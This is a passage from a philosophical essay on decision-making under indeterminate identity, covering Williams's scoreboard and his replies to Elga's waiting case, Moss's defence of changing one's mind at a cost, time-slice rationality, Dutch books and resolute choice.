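The scoreboard protects Alpha from sure losses only if, on each sharpening, he may suppose that he will keep following that sharpening. But if his later choices are a matter of chance, he should presumably take those chances into account now. Elga, commenting on an early version of Williams's theory, showed that an Alpha who does this will turn down free money.

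### Five more minutes

Elga adds an option to the broker's original offer. Alpha can invest, reject, or take a few dollars to wait five minutes, after which Alpha must either invest or reject. Williams counts the dollars as 1 util.

| Course of action | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Wait, then reject | +11 | −89 |

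Waiting seems plainly better. Whatever Alpha might do now, he can do in five minutes and be 1 util better off, whether or not he is Omega. Investing now and rejecting now are therefore both sure losses.

But suppose Alpha is Omega on half of the sharpenings and follows Randomize. He knows that if he waits, he will have a 50 per cent chance of investing and a 50 per cent chance of rejecting. The expected value of waiting is then

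0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = +56 if he is Omega, and

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 if he is not.

If Alpha is Omega, investing now is worth +100, and waiting gives him an even chance of missing a large gain. If he is not Omega, rejecting now is worth −90, and waiting gives him an even chance of wasting his money on a stranger. Waiting is not the best option on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. The scoreboard doesn't change this, because Alpha hasn't yet done anything that would rule out a sharpening.

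This is worse than the buyback, where Caprice permitted a sure loss but never required one. Here Caprice forbids the only option that avoids a sure loss, and the broker can make money from that. Suppose he pays nothing for waiting and charges 4 utils for the right to answer immediately. If Alpha is Omega, waiting is worth +55 and paying to invest at once is worth +96. If he isn't, waiting is worth −95 and paying to reject at once is worth −94. On both sharpenings, Alpha will pay 4 utils to avoid a free five-minute wait.

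Caprice permits Alpha to wait if the broker pays him more than 5 utils, and requires it if the broker pays more than 45. If Alpha is Omega on fewer than 10 per cent of the sharpenings, Caprice permits him to wait even for a single util, because he is then so unlikely to invest later that waiting is the best option if he isn't Omega.

One response is that Alpha is right not to wait, because it can make sense to decide now if you expect to decide badly later. Williams also notes that Elga's case resembles Seidenfeld's example of a rational person forced into a worse course, so someone who agrees with Seidenfeld could accept the result.

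Williams defended the scoreboard as a practical way to end up with a good course of action. The best course is to wait and then invest if Alpha is Omega, and to wait and then reject if he isn't. Both begin with waiting, so if the scoreboard forbids waiting, Alpha has to break the rule at the start to achieve its purpose. Williams says he can't accept that in a theory of decision, and he offers four ways to make the theory recommend waiting.

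### Planning now for later

Alpha may be able to decide now what he will do in five minutes. If so, he is choosing among all four courses of action in the table, and on either sharpening, the best one begins with waiting.

This reply needs some limit on what counts as an option. Suppose someone invites you to bet that you can hit a bullseye with one dart, and will torture you if you miss. If "take the bet and hit the bullseye" were one of your options, it would be the best one, so you should take the bet however bad you are at darts. Williams suggests decision theory is about which intentions to form. If you know you are bad at darts, you can't intend to hit the bullseye. But Alpha can intend to invest in five minutes, even if he can't guarantee he will follow through.

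Williams thinks this might be the right response to Elga's case. It means Alpha takes the money without really postponing the choice, since he decides at the start and only signs the contract later.

However, waiting may have less predictable results. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Omega's prize will rise from 100 utils to 300 during the five minutes. Otherwise, the broker will withdraw the offer and Alpha will keep his money. The broker still pays 1 util for waiting. If Alpha is Omega, planning to wait and to invest if the prize rises is worth 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = +156, which is better than investing now. If he isn't, planning to wait and to reject any offer is worth −89, which is better than rejecting now. But if he expects to choose at random when the prize rises, waiting is worth only +83.5 if he is Omega and −91.5 if he isn't, so he will again prefer to act at once.

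To solve this version by planning, Alpha must decide now what he will do if the prize rises. That is easy enough here, but the prize could depend on anything, such as a United Nations vote in Williams's example. Elga's puzzle would arise again for each possibility that Alpha had not planned for, and only a complete hyperplan would cover them all. Williams had already rejected the advice to choose a hyperplan because no real person can follow it.

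### Following the live hyperplans

Williams's second proposal, *incremental hyperplanning*, refers to hyperplans without requiring Alpha to choose one. On each sharpening, some hyperplan is best, and an act is permitted if it is the next step in the best hyperplan for some live sharpening. Alpha never has to work out the rest of the plan. In Elga's case, waiting is the next step on every sharpening, so Alpha must wait. After the five minutes, all the sharpenings are still live, and he may either invest or reject.

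Williams thinks this could be a stable answer, but he sees two drawbacks. We normally explain what people do by what they believe and want and how these bear on the options in front of them. Incremental hyperplanning instead explains an act by how it fits into a huge plan that the agent has never considered. It also doesn't explain what was wrong with the argument against waiting, in which Alpha reached +56 and −94 by multiplying values by probabilities in the usual way. Williams finds it "terribly unsatisfying" simply to declare that such reasoning doesn't apply.

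### Conditionalizing on future choices

Perhaps Alpha can keep the usual calculation and change the probabilities. He knows that there is a 50 per cent chance that he will invest after waiting. It seems to follow that he should be 50 per cent confident that he will. This inference relies on what David Lewis called the Principal Principle, the rule that you should match your credences to the chances you know. The rule has exceptions. If you have seen a fair coin land heads, you should be certain that it did, even though you know the chance was 50 per cent.

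To conditionalize on a claim is to update your credences as if you had learned that the claim is true. Williams's third proposal is that Alpha should calculate the value of waiting, on each sharpening, after conditionalizing on the claim that he will later do what is best on that sharpening. If he is Omega, he assumes that he will invest, and waiting is worth

1 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 1 = +101.

If he isn't, he assumes that he will reject, and waiting is worth

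0 × (−100) + 1 × (−90) + 1 = −89.

Waiting is now the best option on both sharpenings.

The obvious objection is that Alpha has learned nothing about what he will do. He couldn't learn both of the things he is assuming, since he can't both invest and reject. Williams points out that other decision theories also adjust probabilities, by telling you to evaluate an act using the probabilities you would have on the supposition that you perform it. But the purpose of that adjustment is clearly to work out what the act would lead to, whereas Alpha is making an assumption about a different act, which he will choose later.

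Williams wrote in a 2013 draft that the proposal "remains ad hoc", and he reaches much the same verdict in the published article. He ultimately treats it as a supplement to incremental hyperplanning. The hyperplans determine what Alpha should do, and the adjusted calculation is a shortcut that gives the same answer. On this view, the shortcut corrects an error in ordinary reasoning about future choices.

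### Mind-making

In his last and more ambitious proposal, Williams accepts Elga's description of the options and the usual method of calculation, and says that Alpha's actual credences about his future choices should be 1 and 0.

We normally assume that people in a decision tree know they will stay rational. An agent shouldn't take money to postpone a decision if he is likely to go mad in the meantime, but Elga's case has no such danger. So Alpha should be certain that he will choose rationally in five minutes. If this means only that he will do something permissible, that certainty doesn't help him, because he might still choose either option.

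Williams suggests that if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it may also be indeterminate whether Alpha *should believe* that he is, and therefore what rationality requires him to do. On the sharpening where he is Omega, rationality requires him to invest. An Alpha who is certain that he will be rational is then certain, on that sharpening, that he will invest after waiting. On the other sharpening, he is certain that he will reject. This gives +101 and −89 again, but now using Alpha's own probabilities.

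An Alpha who invests has "immunity from neutral rational criticism", but he can't claim that he was determinately rational. His choice has the same status as the weakly permissible acts that a neutral audience is in no position to call wrong.

The drawback is that none of Alpha's credences in investing is 0.5, even though he knows that there is a 50 per cent chance that he will invest. Williams replies that Lewis had already allowed credences to differ from known chances when someone has information about how a chance process will turn out, which Lewis called "inadmissible evidence". The assumption that Alpha will choose rationally counts as information of this kind.

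If Alpha can be certain he will be rational in the future, he should presumably think he was rational in the past too. Suppose he has just invested. On the sharpening where he isn't Omega, this was irrational. That sharpening is now struck out on the scoreboard, but if the scoreboard only records what he has done, the sharpening is still part of his state of mind. He is then certain that he will always be rational from now on, even though his past choices were at best rational on some sharpenings and irrational on others.

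To avoid this, Williams proposes the *mind-making* reading of the theory, on which Alpha actually makes up his mind when he acts. By investing, he forms the belief that he is Omega, and his set-valued state of mind shrinks to the sharpenings on which that is true. Investing was rational on all of them. The new belief is arbitrary, but Williams thinks Alpha can also see it as a response to evidence. Alpha assumes that he acts rationally, observes that he invested, and concludes that investing was rational, which is true only if he is Omega.

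This gives Williams an answer to Elga's objection to Narrow, which was that putting on a poncho gives you no evidence that it will rain, even if you are certain that you dress rationally. Wearing one is rational if rain is likely enough on your evidence, whether or not it rains. On the mind-making view, what Alpha should believe depends directly on whether he is Omega, so the inference is at least valid. But Alpha also knows that he chose at random, and a duplicate who rejected the offer could use the same reasoning to conclude that he isn't Omega. If you discovered that your belief about tomorrow's weather came from a random process, you would give it up.

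Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, gives a different argument for mind-making. Suppose the broker offers Alpha a holiday now in exchange for hard labour by Omega later. Accepting is acceptable if and only if Alpha is Omega, since otherwise he is forcing another person to labour for his holiday. If he accepts, he must make his later choices as if he were Omega, or his choices as a whole will be wrong on every sharpening. He will then behave just like someone who believes that he is Omega, and Williams thinks it would take special pleading to deny that he believes it. That seems too quick, since a lawyer can consistently argue for a client's innocence throughout a trial without believing in it.

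Williams regards two of the four replies as stable: mind-making and incremental hyperplanning, on which the scoreboard is only bookkeeping. He is attracted to mind-making but doesn't want the rest of the theory to depend on it. When he turned to moral choices in *Indeterminate Oughts*, he built on the mind-making model.

### Moss's objections to mind-making

Sarah Moss objects that mind-making, which was supposed to permit Alpha to take the money and wait, requires him to do so. Waiting is now best on every sharpening, so Caprice forbids him to act at once, even if the broker offers only a cent. Suppose Alpha has thought hard about the offer, feels ready to invest and is afraid that he will waver if he waits. It seems reasonable for him to give up a cent to settle the matter, but mind-making implies that he may not.

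It does so because Alpha has to be certain that he won't waver in the wrong direction. Moss thinks that this requires every opinion in his set to involve wishful thinking. On the sharpening where investing would be best, he has to be certain for that reason that he will invest, and on the sharpening where rejecting would be best, he has to be certain for that reason that he will reject. Normally, the fact that an act would be good for you is not enough to make you certain that you will do it.

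Moss also objects that Alpha has to ignore evidence that he tends to vacillate. Suppose the Cabinet's makers have already given him the same choice a hundred times, wiping his memory after each trial, and now show him that he invested 52 times and rejected 48 times. Anyone else would conclude that he is about equally likely to do either. Lewis's exception doesn't seem to help, because it applies to people who have information about how things will turn out. Alpha has only the assumption that he will choose rationally, and the record counts against it, since he chose wrongly 48 times if he is Omega and 52 times if he isn't.

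Her remaining objection is about betting. If Alpha is certain on every sharpening that he will choose correctly, he must bet on it at any odds. This may seem harmless, since nobody could settle a bet on whether he chose correctly. But the broker can get the same effect with a contract whose terms are perfectly clear. Suppose that, while Alpha is waiting, the broker offers him these terms:

- If Alpha later invests, he loses 99 utils before he enters the Cabinet and Omega gains 100.
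- If Alpha later rejects, he gains 1 util before he enters the Cabinet and Omega loses 100.

| What Alpha later does | Effect if Alpha is Omega | Effect if Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invests | +1 | −99 |
| Rejects | −99 | +1 |

Under the contract, Alpha gains 1 util if he makes the right choice and loses 99 if he makes the wrong one. On the mind-making view, he is certain on both sharpenings that he will choose correctly, so he has to sign. Yet he knows that his chance of choosing correctly is 50 per cent on either sharpening. At those chances, he loses 49 utils on average by signing, whether or not he is Omega. This is like the earlier case of the fair coin and the made-up word "hails". It may be indeterminate which choice is correct, but the chance of making it is the same on every sharpening, so Alpha seems to have no reason for a credence other than 0.5 that he will choose correctly.

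Similar contracts would not harm someone with precise credences, who can also assume that they will stay rational. Their beliefs and desires already favor one option, so they have good reason to expect to choose it. Nothing in Alpha's state of mind favors investing over rejecting, so being rational doesn't make either choice more predictable.

A weaker proposal would ask Alpha to be confident, rather than certain, that he will choose correctly, but he would still have to be very confident. At a payment of 1 util, waiting beats investing on the survival sharpening only if his credence that he will later invest is above 89/90, or about 98.9 per cent. On the other sharpening, his credence that he will later reject must exceed 90 per cent. If the payment falls to a tenth of a util, these figures rise to about 99.9 and 99 per cent. For any level of confidence short of certainty, the broker can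 revive the puzzle by offering a small enough payment.

The theory could instead permit Alpha to be certain that he will choose correctly, without requiring it. His set of opinions could then include both confident ones and ones that match the known chances. He would be allowed to wait, because waiting is best according to the confident opinions, but he would no longer have to wait or sign the broker's new contract. However, he would still be allowed to sign it and to invest at once, which is a sure loss. The theory would also have to explain why a rational person may be certain of something that the evidence makes no more likely than a coin toss.

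Incremental hyperplanning avoids the complaint about wishful thinking, since it involves no claim about what Alpha expects to do. But it requires him to wait, however often he has vacillated in the past, and to sign the contract. He must sign because both candidate plans begin that way. If he is Omega, the best plan is to sign and then invest, and if he isn't, it is to sign and then reject. Signing doesn't lead to a sure loss, as Williams could point out, because whichever choice Alpha goes on to make, his whole course of action will be best on some sharpening. But avoiding a sure loss gives him little protection, since on either sharpening he has given himself an even chance of losing 99 utils in order to gain 1.

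Elga's case is easier to accept than this one because waiting there is safe even if Alpha doesn't trust himself to choose correctly. Whichever choice he makes after the wait, he will be better off than if he had made it at once. One could tell him to take the money for this reason alone, without giving a general rule about future choices. But he would still need an answer to the calculation that puts waiting at +56 and −94, which is the same kind of calculation that rightly warns him not to sign the contract.

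### Choosing at random and flipping a coin

If Alpha takes the money and waits, he will choose at random between investing and rejecting. Williams argues that flipping a coin to avoid the five-minute wait would be a different act, and that his theory forbids it.

When you pick one of two equally good cupcakes at random, "at random" describes how you choose, as "quickly" or "confidently" might. If you instead flip a coin, or ask a friend to hand you whichever cupcake the coin selects, you have chosen a third option. This doesn't help you decide, because flipping the coin is exactly as good as taking either cupcake, and you now have a three-way tie. If you can pick the coin flip from three equally good options, you could have picked a cupcake from the original two.

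The difference is harmless with cupcakes. Williams changes Elga's case to show that it matters under indeterminacy. In the new version, Alpha can invest, reject, or let a fair coin decide, and receives 1 util for using the coin.

| Option | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Flip the coin | +56 | −94 |

The same figures made waiting look bad, but this time none of the four replies can change them. The replies all work by changing how Alpha treats his future choices, and he has none after the flip. Flipping the coin is not the best option on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it.

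Apart from the 1 util, flipping the coin is worth +55 or −95, the same as the half-investment the broker might have offered at the start. Caprice forbids both because they are compromises.

Waiting and the coin both give Alpha a 50 per cent chance of investing, a 50 per cent chance of rejecting and a payment of 1 util. But if one of Williams's replies to Elga is correct, waiting is worth +101 or −89, depending on the sharpening, while the coin is worth +56 or −94. (Williams's own table for this comparison leaves out the util for waiting.) Waiting is then better on both sharpenings, so Alpha must choose it over the coin. Williams calls this a bias towards "authentic, first-person decision-making" and finds it intriguing and puzzling. He sees no argument that it is wrong, so he treats it as a prediction of the theory.

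One argument against it is that the bias can cost Alpha something. Suppose the broker charges him 4 utils to wait and choose for himself, on top of the usual payment of 1. Waiting is then worth +97 or −93, which is still better than the coin on both sharpenings, so Alpha pays. If a hundred duplicates pay the fee and another hundred use the coin, about half of each group will invest. Those who paid will be 4 utils worse off than those who made the same choice by coin, and they seem to have got nothing for the fee.

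Our moral reactions give Williams some support. In another case from *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Alpha will receive some benefits in return for forced labour, and he must decide whether Omega or a third person, Beta, will do it. Omega's labour would be twice as hard and last twice as long. Alpha ought to do the work himself if he is Omega, and otherwise he ought to choose Beta, who would suffer less. Williams thinks it would be callous to settle this by flipping a coin, though a coin is fine for choosing between two equally good options. But it might seem just as callous to choose at random without a coin. We may be objecting that Alpha doesn't take the decision seriously, and Randomize doesn't obviously avoid that objection.

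Williams also distinguishes choosing for oneself from flipping the coin because they can lead to different results when more choices follow. Suppose the broker will offer the buyback to anyone who has invested. If Alpha chooses for himself and invests, the scoreboard requires him to refuse the buyback. If he invests because of the coin flip, he has no reason to strike out any sharpenings, since using the coin did not favor one over another. He may then cancel when the broker returns. That leaves him at +6 or −94, including the payment for using the coin, which is 4 utils worse on either sharpening than rejecting the contract at the start. If he follows Randomize after the flip, he will invest and then cancel 25 per cent of the time, as often as he did before he had a scoreboard.

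On the mind-making view, this is because Alpha makes up his mind when he chooses at random, whereas flipping a coin is an attempt to stay neutral. But a coin doesn't have to leave him neutral, since he could decide in advance to treat heads as settling that he is Omega and tails as settling that he isn't, and strike out sharpenings accordingly. He would then refuse the buyback after heads, just as he would if he had chosen to invest without the coin. So Alpha's willingness to stand by the result protects him from the broker, and he can have that willingness with or without a coin.

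## Is it irrational to change one's mind at a cost?

The broker can't exploit Alpha as long as Alpha stands by his earlier choices. Sarah Moss asks whether rationality requires him to. She calls a rule *Restrictive* if Alpha's past choices limit which sharpenings he may act on now, and *Liberal* if they don't. Her article *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015) defends Liberal, even though it permits sure losses.

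Restrictive and Liberal differ on the broker's investment and loan. Restrictive works like Williams's scoreboard, so once Alpha has accepted or refused the investment, he must do the opposite with the loan. Liberal lets him accept or refuse the loan whatever he did with the investment. If he refused the investment because he might not be Omega, he can then refuse the loan because he might be Omega, and so forgo a guaranteed 5 utils. He can also accept both contracts, which Caprice forbids when he decides about them together.

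### Rationality one moment at a time

Liberal fits a wider view on which we should judge a person's rationality one *time slice* at a time. A time slice is an agent as it is at one moment, considered apart from its past and future. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, divides the view into two claims:

- *Synchronicity*: the attitudes you ought to have at a given time don't directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times.
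- *Impartiality*: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Synchronicity lets your past affect what you ought to believe, but only through your present state of mind. Hedden illustrates this with Frank Arntzenius's story of two roads to the city of Shangri La. A fair coin decides whether you travel by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memories on arrival with false memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way, you are justifiably certain of your route. Once you arrive, you should be only 50 per cent confident that you came by the mountains, since you would have the same memories either way and can no longer tell that you were once certain.

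Hedden states both claims for attitudes, and Moss applies the same approach to action. Restrictive conflicts with Synchronicity because it makes what Alpha may do now depend on his history. Suppose Alpha refused the investment this morning and has forgotten about it, while a duplicate of Alpha never received the offer. They now have the same beliefs and desires, and the broker offers each the loan. Restrictive requires Alpha to accept the loan but permits the duplicate to refuse it.

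One could repair Restrictive by counting only the choices that Alpha remembers, since his memories are part of his present state of mind. The repaired rule satisfies Synchronicity but still conflicts with Impartiality. If Alpha learns that his duplicate refused the investment this morning, nobody would think this obliges Alpha to accept the loan. Under the repaired rule, remembering his own refusal does oblige him, although in both cases he holds no contract and the loan would have the same effect on him.

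### Turning back

Moss begins her defence of Liberal with ties between options. Someone choosing between two equally good cupcakes may reach for the left one and then take the right one, because having reached for the left one is not a reason to eat it. A past act can matter because it changed what you can get or because you learned something from it, but Moss denies that it is a reason in itself.

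When two options are tied, changing your mind is rational only if it is free. If swapping equally good cupcakes costs a cent, you should keep the one you have. Alpha's options are not tied in this way, because a small cost doesn't settle which he should choose. A defence of *costly* mind-changing therefore needs cases in which someone is torn. Moss compares people in such cases to those facing moral dilemmas.

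Her best-known example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to fight with the Free French. Suppose he gets on a train to join them, then changes his mind and goes home. He has wasted the fare and would have done better to stay at home, whether his duty to his mother or his duty to France was more important. His journey is a sure loss by the same test as Alpha's, with his two duties in place of the two sharpenings. Yet it seems harsh to call him irrational for turning back.

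Moss extends the defence to people who are torn between beliefs. In another of her cases, a wildfire threatens a friend's photographs and manuscripts, and there isn't time to save both. Someone torn about which to save might set out for the photographs and then turn back for the manuscripts. Going straight for the manuscripts would have been better, but it may still be reasonable to turn back.

These cases are good evidence that a rational person can end up with a sure loss. They are weaker evidence about Alpha, who knows both offers in advance and may switch within minutes. The student has a train journey in which to imagine his mother alone, and he may discover that he cares about her more than he thought, whereas Alpha learns nothing new between the investment and the loan. The student's case would be comparable if he got off at the next stop, three minutes later, without having thought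 of anything new. We would then suspect that he hadn't made up his mind before he boarded.

A choice can be rational even when one foresees that one might reverse it at a cost. Suppose the student knows when he boards the train that there is an even chance he will turn back. If it is the last train, boarding still makes sense because it is the only way to keep the option of fighting. Alpha had a similar reason for investing when he expected to cancel half the time.

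Moss concedes that switching looks irrational when it is quick, repeated or strategic. This concession matters a great deal in Alpha's case, because his choices can be minutes apart. A defender of Liberal can explain part of this apparent irrationality without giving up the time-slice view. If Alpha refuses the investment while already intending to refuse the loan, he intends at that moment a course that is worse on every sharpening than another he could intend. This violates a norm that concerns only his present intentions.

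It is harder to explain what is wrong with quick switching that Alpha never planned. We can say that the student should have thought for longer before acting. But Alpha could think about his survival for years without getting any closer to an answer, so he can't be at fault for acting before he had finished thinking.

### Who is who?

Hedden's main argument for the time-slice view relies on puzzles about identity like the Cabinet. A woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or not at all.

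Suppose Lefty immediately learns something new. Hedden argues that we can work out what she should now believe from her present evidence, without first deciding whether she used to be Pre. We would have to decide this to apply *Conditionalization*, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Under this rule, when you learn something, your new credences should equal the credences *you* previously had on the supposition that it was true. Lefty's new credences must therefore match Pre's old conditional credences if and only if Lefty is Pre. Hedden concludes that norms of rationality should not mention personal identity.

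The same reasoning applies to norms of action. Restrictive limits Lefty's options because of what Pre did only if Lefty is Pre. If it is indeterminate whether she is, the rule gives no answer about choices made partly before and partly after entering the Cabinet. It does give an answer about the broker's offers, since Alpha receives them all before he enters, so Hedden's argument bears on those offers only indirectly. If Lefty's obligations don't depend on whether she used to be Pre, we need to explain why Alpha's should depend on whether he was the man who refused the investment.

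A selfish Alpha can still care whether he is Omega, since a norm that people should pursue whatever they want can be impersonal. The argument is a greater threat to Williams's mind-making view, on which what Alpha should believe depends on whether he is Omega.

A defender of norms over time could replace identity with the psychological continuity that Parfit thinks matters in survival. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and it is unclear how a person could be, say, 60 per cent bound by earlier credences. He also objects that the defender would need to explain why continuity matters here. What you should believe depends on evidence, and the fact that someone psychologically continuous with you once held an opinion is not usually evidence that it is true.

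In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes adds that making these norms depend on personal identity has strange results. His argument uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart. Many philosophers think that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Others say 1/2.

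Suppose that after tails, it is a newly made duplicate who wakes on Tuesday instead of Beauty. Someone who thinks identity matters may answer 1/3 in the original case and 1/2 in this one. Builes then describes cases in between, where a surgeon replaces some percentage of Beauty's body with duplicate parts before Tuesday. At 50 per cent, Beauty might be half confident that she would be the person who wakes on Tuesday. Her credence in heads would then be

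1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12.

If she spent Monday morning reading philosophy articles and her confidence that she was the same person fell to 1/4, her credence in heads would rise to 11/24. (Builes gives 3/8, but that is the credence when her confidence is 3/4.) It is absurd that someone could learn about a coin toss by studying the metaphysics of identity.

The case is even stranger if it is indeterminate who wakes on Tuesday. Beauty's credence in heads would then be 1/3 on some sharpenings and 1/2 on others, so her credence about a fair coin would be imprecise only because that person's identity was indeterminate.

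The time-slice view has its own drawback here. Builes argues that its supporters should set Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both when she wakes and when the experimenters tell her it is Monday. Many philosophers expect her credence to rise when she learns the day, since she has ruled out one of the awakenings that follow tails. Builes replies that this expectation relies on a norm about how credences should change over time, which a time-slice theorist need not accept. But anyone who finds that norm more obvious than the time-slice view can use it to argue against the view.

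### Losses that two people share

If one's earlier and later selves are like two people, then a sure loss over time is like a loss that two people suffer together. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can profit from a pair of people without either of them being irrational. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that it will rain, and a friend is only 10 per cent confident. A bookmaker sells you a ticket for 75 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, and sells your friend one for 85 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together you pay $1.60 and get back a dollar whether or not it rains, but that doesn't mean you and your friend have to agree about the weather.

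According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bruno de Finetti called credences *incoherent* if they make someone vulnerable to a Dutch book. The word fits credences that conflict at a single moment, but Christensen's example raises the question of whether it also fits a conflict between credences held at different times.

Hedden discusses a Dutch book of this kind against people who violate Conditionalization. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that it will be cloudy at noon and 75 per cent confident that, if so, it will rain tonight. But if you see clouds, you will become only 65 per cent confident of rain. A bookmaker pays you a cent to take Bets 1 and 2 in the morning. If it is cloudy at noon, he pays you another cent to take Bet 3.

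| | Clouds and rain | Clouds, no rain | No clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero according to your credences when you accept it, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. You lose nearly $5 whatever the weather.

Hedden thinks this argument begs the question because it assumes that your morning self and your noon self can't jointly bring about a bad result unless one of them is irrational. Nobody makes that assumption about two separate people. He compares the bets to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Similarly, each self prefers to accept its own bets and wants the other to decline. Hedden makes the same objection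 to Elga's argument against imprecise credences.

The investment and the loan fit this pattern exactly if Alpha changes sharpenings in between. He first refuses the investment on the sharpening where he is not Omega. This saves him 10 utils there whatever he does about the loan, but he would gain 15 by later accepting the loan. He then refuses the loan on the sharpening where he is Omega. This saves him 10 there whatever he did before, but he would be 15 better off if he had accepted the investment. Each refusal saves him 10 utils on the sharpening he acts on and loses him 15 on the other, so he ends up with nothing instead of the 5 he would have gained by accepting both.

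Hedden says that the exploited selves lose money because they disagree about how to pursue their shared interests, but Alpha has the same opinions when he decides about the investment and when he decides about the loan. The same is true of the person in Elga's case, who learns nothing between the bets. So their losses don't come from one self believing something that the other doubts.

A closer comparison is a married couple who share a bank account and the same very imprecise credence about rain. A stranger offers Bet A to the husband and then Bet B to the wife. If they are in separate rooms and both refuse, they have been unlucky. If the wife knows that her husband has refused Bet A, she may still feel that his refusal makes Bet B no more attractive, which is Moss's point. But if they had breakfast together and knew that both offers were coming, we would criticize them for not agreeing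 then that at least one of them would accept, even if neither made a mistake when refusing.

Alpha is more like the couple at breakfast, since he can remember his first choice and knows about both offers in advance. Christensen's point shows that a bookmaker's profit doesn't prove anyone irrational, but people with the same opinions and the same bank account may still have a reason to coordinate.

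### Why not switch all the time?

The time-slice view also has to explain why some changes of mind seem irrational. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything in between. A conference of physicists may hold just as many views without anyone being irrational. The contrast suggests you have to be consistent with yourself in a way you don't have to be with colleagues.

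Hedden instead explains the contrast by differences in evidence. The physicists at the conference have different evidence from one another, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day. *Uniqueness* is the principle that any total body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of belief. If it is true, most of Frank's opinions must be irrational when he holds them. Someone who always believes what their present evidence supports will then keep the same beliefs as long as their evidence stays the same, so no separate norm of stability is needed.

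Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, examines this strategy, which explains away norms over time by using rules for single moments that imitate them. Even if the strategy works for belief, it doesn't help much with Alpha's choices. Hedden allows the unique rational state to be imprecise, and Alpha's set-valued state of mind can stay the same from one offer to the next. Caprice still permits him to act on one sharpening and then on another, so his choices can be as fickle as Frank's.

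Uniqueness strengthens the earlier objection that mind-making would lead duplicates to opposite beliefs, unless each duplicate's own choice counts as new evidence for him.

Hedden also suggests an alternative for people who reject Uniqueness. They could say that you should never be *disposed* to abandon your present credences for others without a reason, although you do nothing wrong if you later happen to do so. Under a similar norm, Alpha should not be disposed to switch sharpenings. This would explain why repeated switching looks bad, since it is good evidence of that disposition. But Alpha has this disposition if he follows Randomize afresh at each choice, so he would have to give up that form of Randomize or reject the norm.

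### Norms for reasoning

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that we should judge some things that no time slice can do. He compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. A flying arrow occupies a single place at each instant, so it doesn't move at any instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Likewise, even if your state of mind at each moment settles what you ought to believe then, there may be further norms about what you do over an interval. For example, if a police officer shouts "Don't move!", you can only disobey over an interval, because moving takes time.

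Podgorski thinks that these further norms apply to mental processes such as reasoning. In one of his examples, Minnie lies whenever she makes a promise, except on the thirteenth of the month, when she is too superstitious to break one. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You know all this and start to form the belief that she will come, but just as you finish, you forget the date. Your evidence at that moment suggests that she won't come, so a pure time-slice theorist has to say you should believe she won't. Podgorski thinks it was rational to form the belief that she will, because you were responding to the evidence you had while you were reasoning.

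Another of his examples divides a piece of reasoning between two people. Lightning strikes one of them halfway through and makes her forget her evidence. Elsewhere, lightning puts the other person's brain into just the state needed to finish the reasoning. Together they go through the same series of mental states as one person who reasons well. But neither has formed a belief in response to evidence, so we miss something important if we look only at time slices.

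This gives Podgorski an answer to Hedden's question about why psychological continuity should matter. If continuity consists of causal connections between mental states, and the norms apply to patterns of such connections, then the norms apply only where there is continuity. So we can judge a process of reasoning that started in New York and finished in Los Angeles without knowing whether Lefty is Pre.

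He also doubts that Uniqueness can explain what is wrong with Fickle Frank. If Frank's evidence consists of what he believes, it changes whenever his beliefs do. If it consists of what he knows, wild changes of belief may destroy his knowledge. If it consists only of his present experiences, it supports very little. A time-slice theorist needs a kind of evidence that is rich enough to support our beliefs but doesn't change when we are fickle.

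In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be norms on processes such as reasoning, as long as those norms derive from more basic ones about single moments.

Podgorski's argument concerns belief, and how far it applies to Alpha depends on whether Alpha's two choices belong to one process of reasoning. If Alpha considers both of the broker's offers together, refusing both looks like a failure to finish a single piece of reasoning. If the offers arrive a year apart and he considers each on its own, he has carried out two processes, and there may be nothing wrong with either. This would explain why quick switching looks worse than slow switching, which a strict time-slice theorist has difficulty explaining. But it gives Alpha less protection than Restrictive does, because the broker could leave enough time between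 his offers for Alpha to start thinking afresh.

### Keeping to a plan

Gauthier and McClennen defend resolute choice, which gives Alpha a more practical reason not to switch. Gauthier often argues from cases of cooperation. Suppose two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but one farmer's crop ripens a week earlier. Once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing more by returning the help. If she can predict that he won't return it, she won't help him. A farmer who keeps to his plans will therefore do better than one who reconsiders each week.

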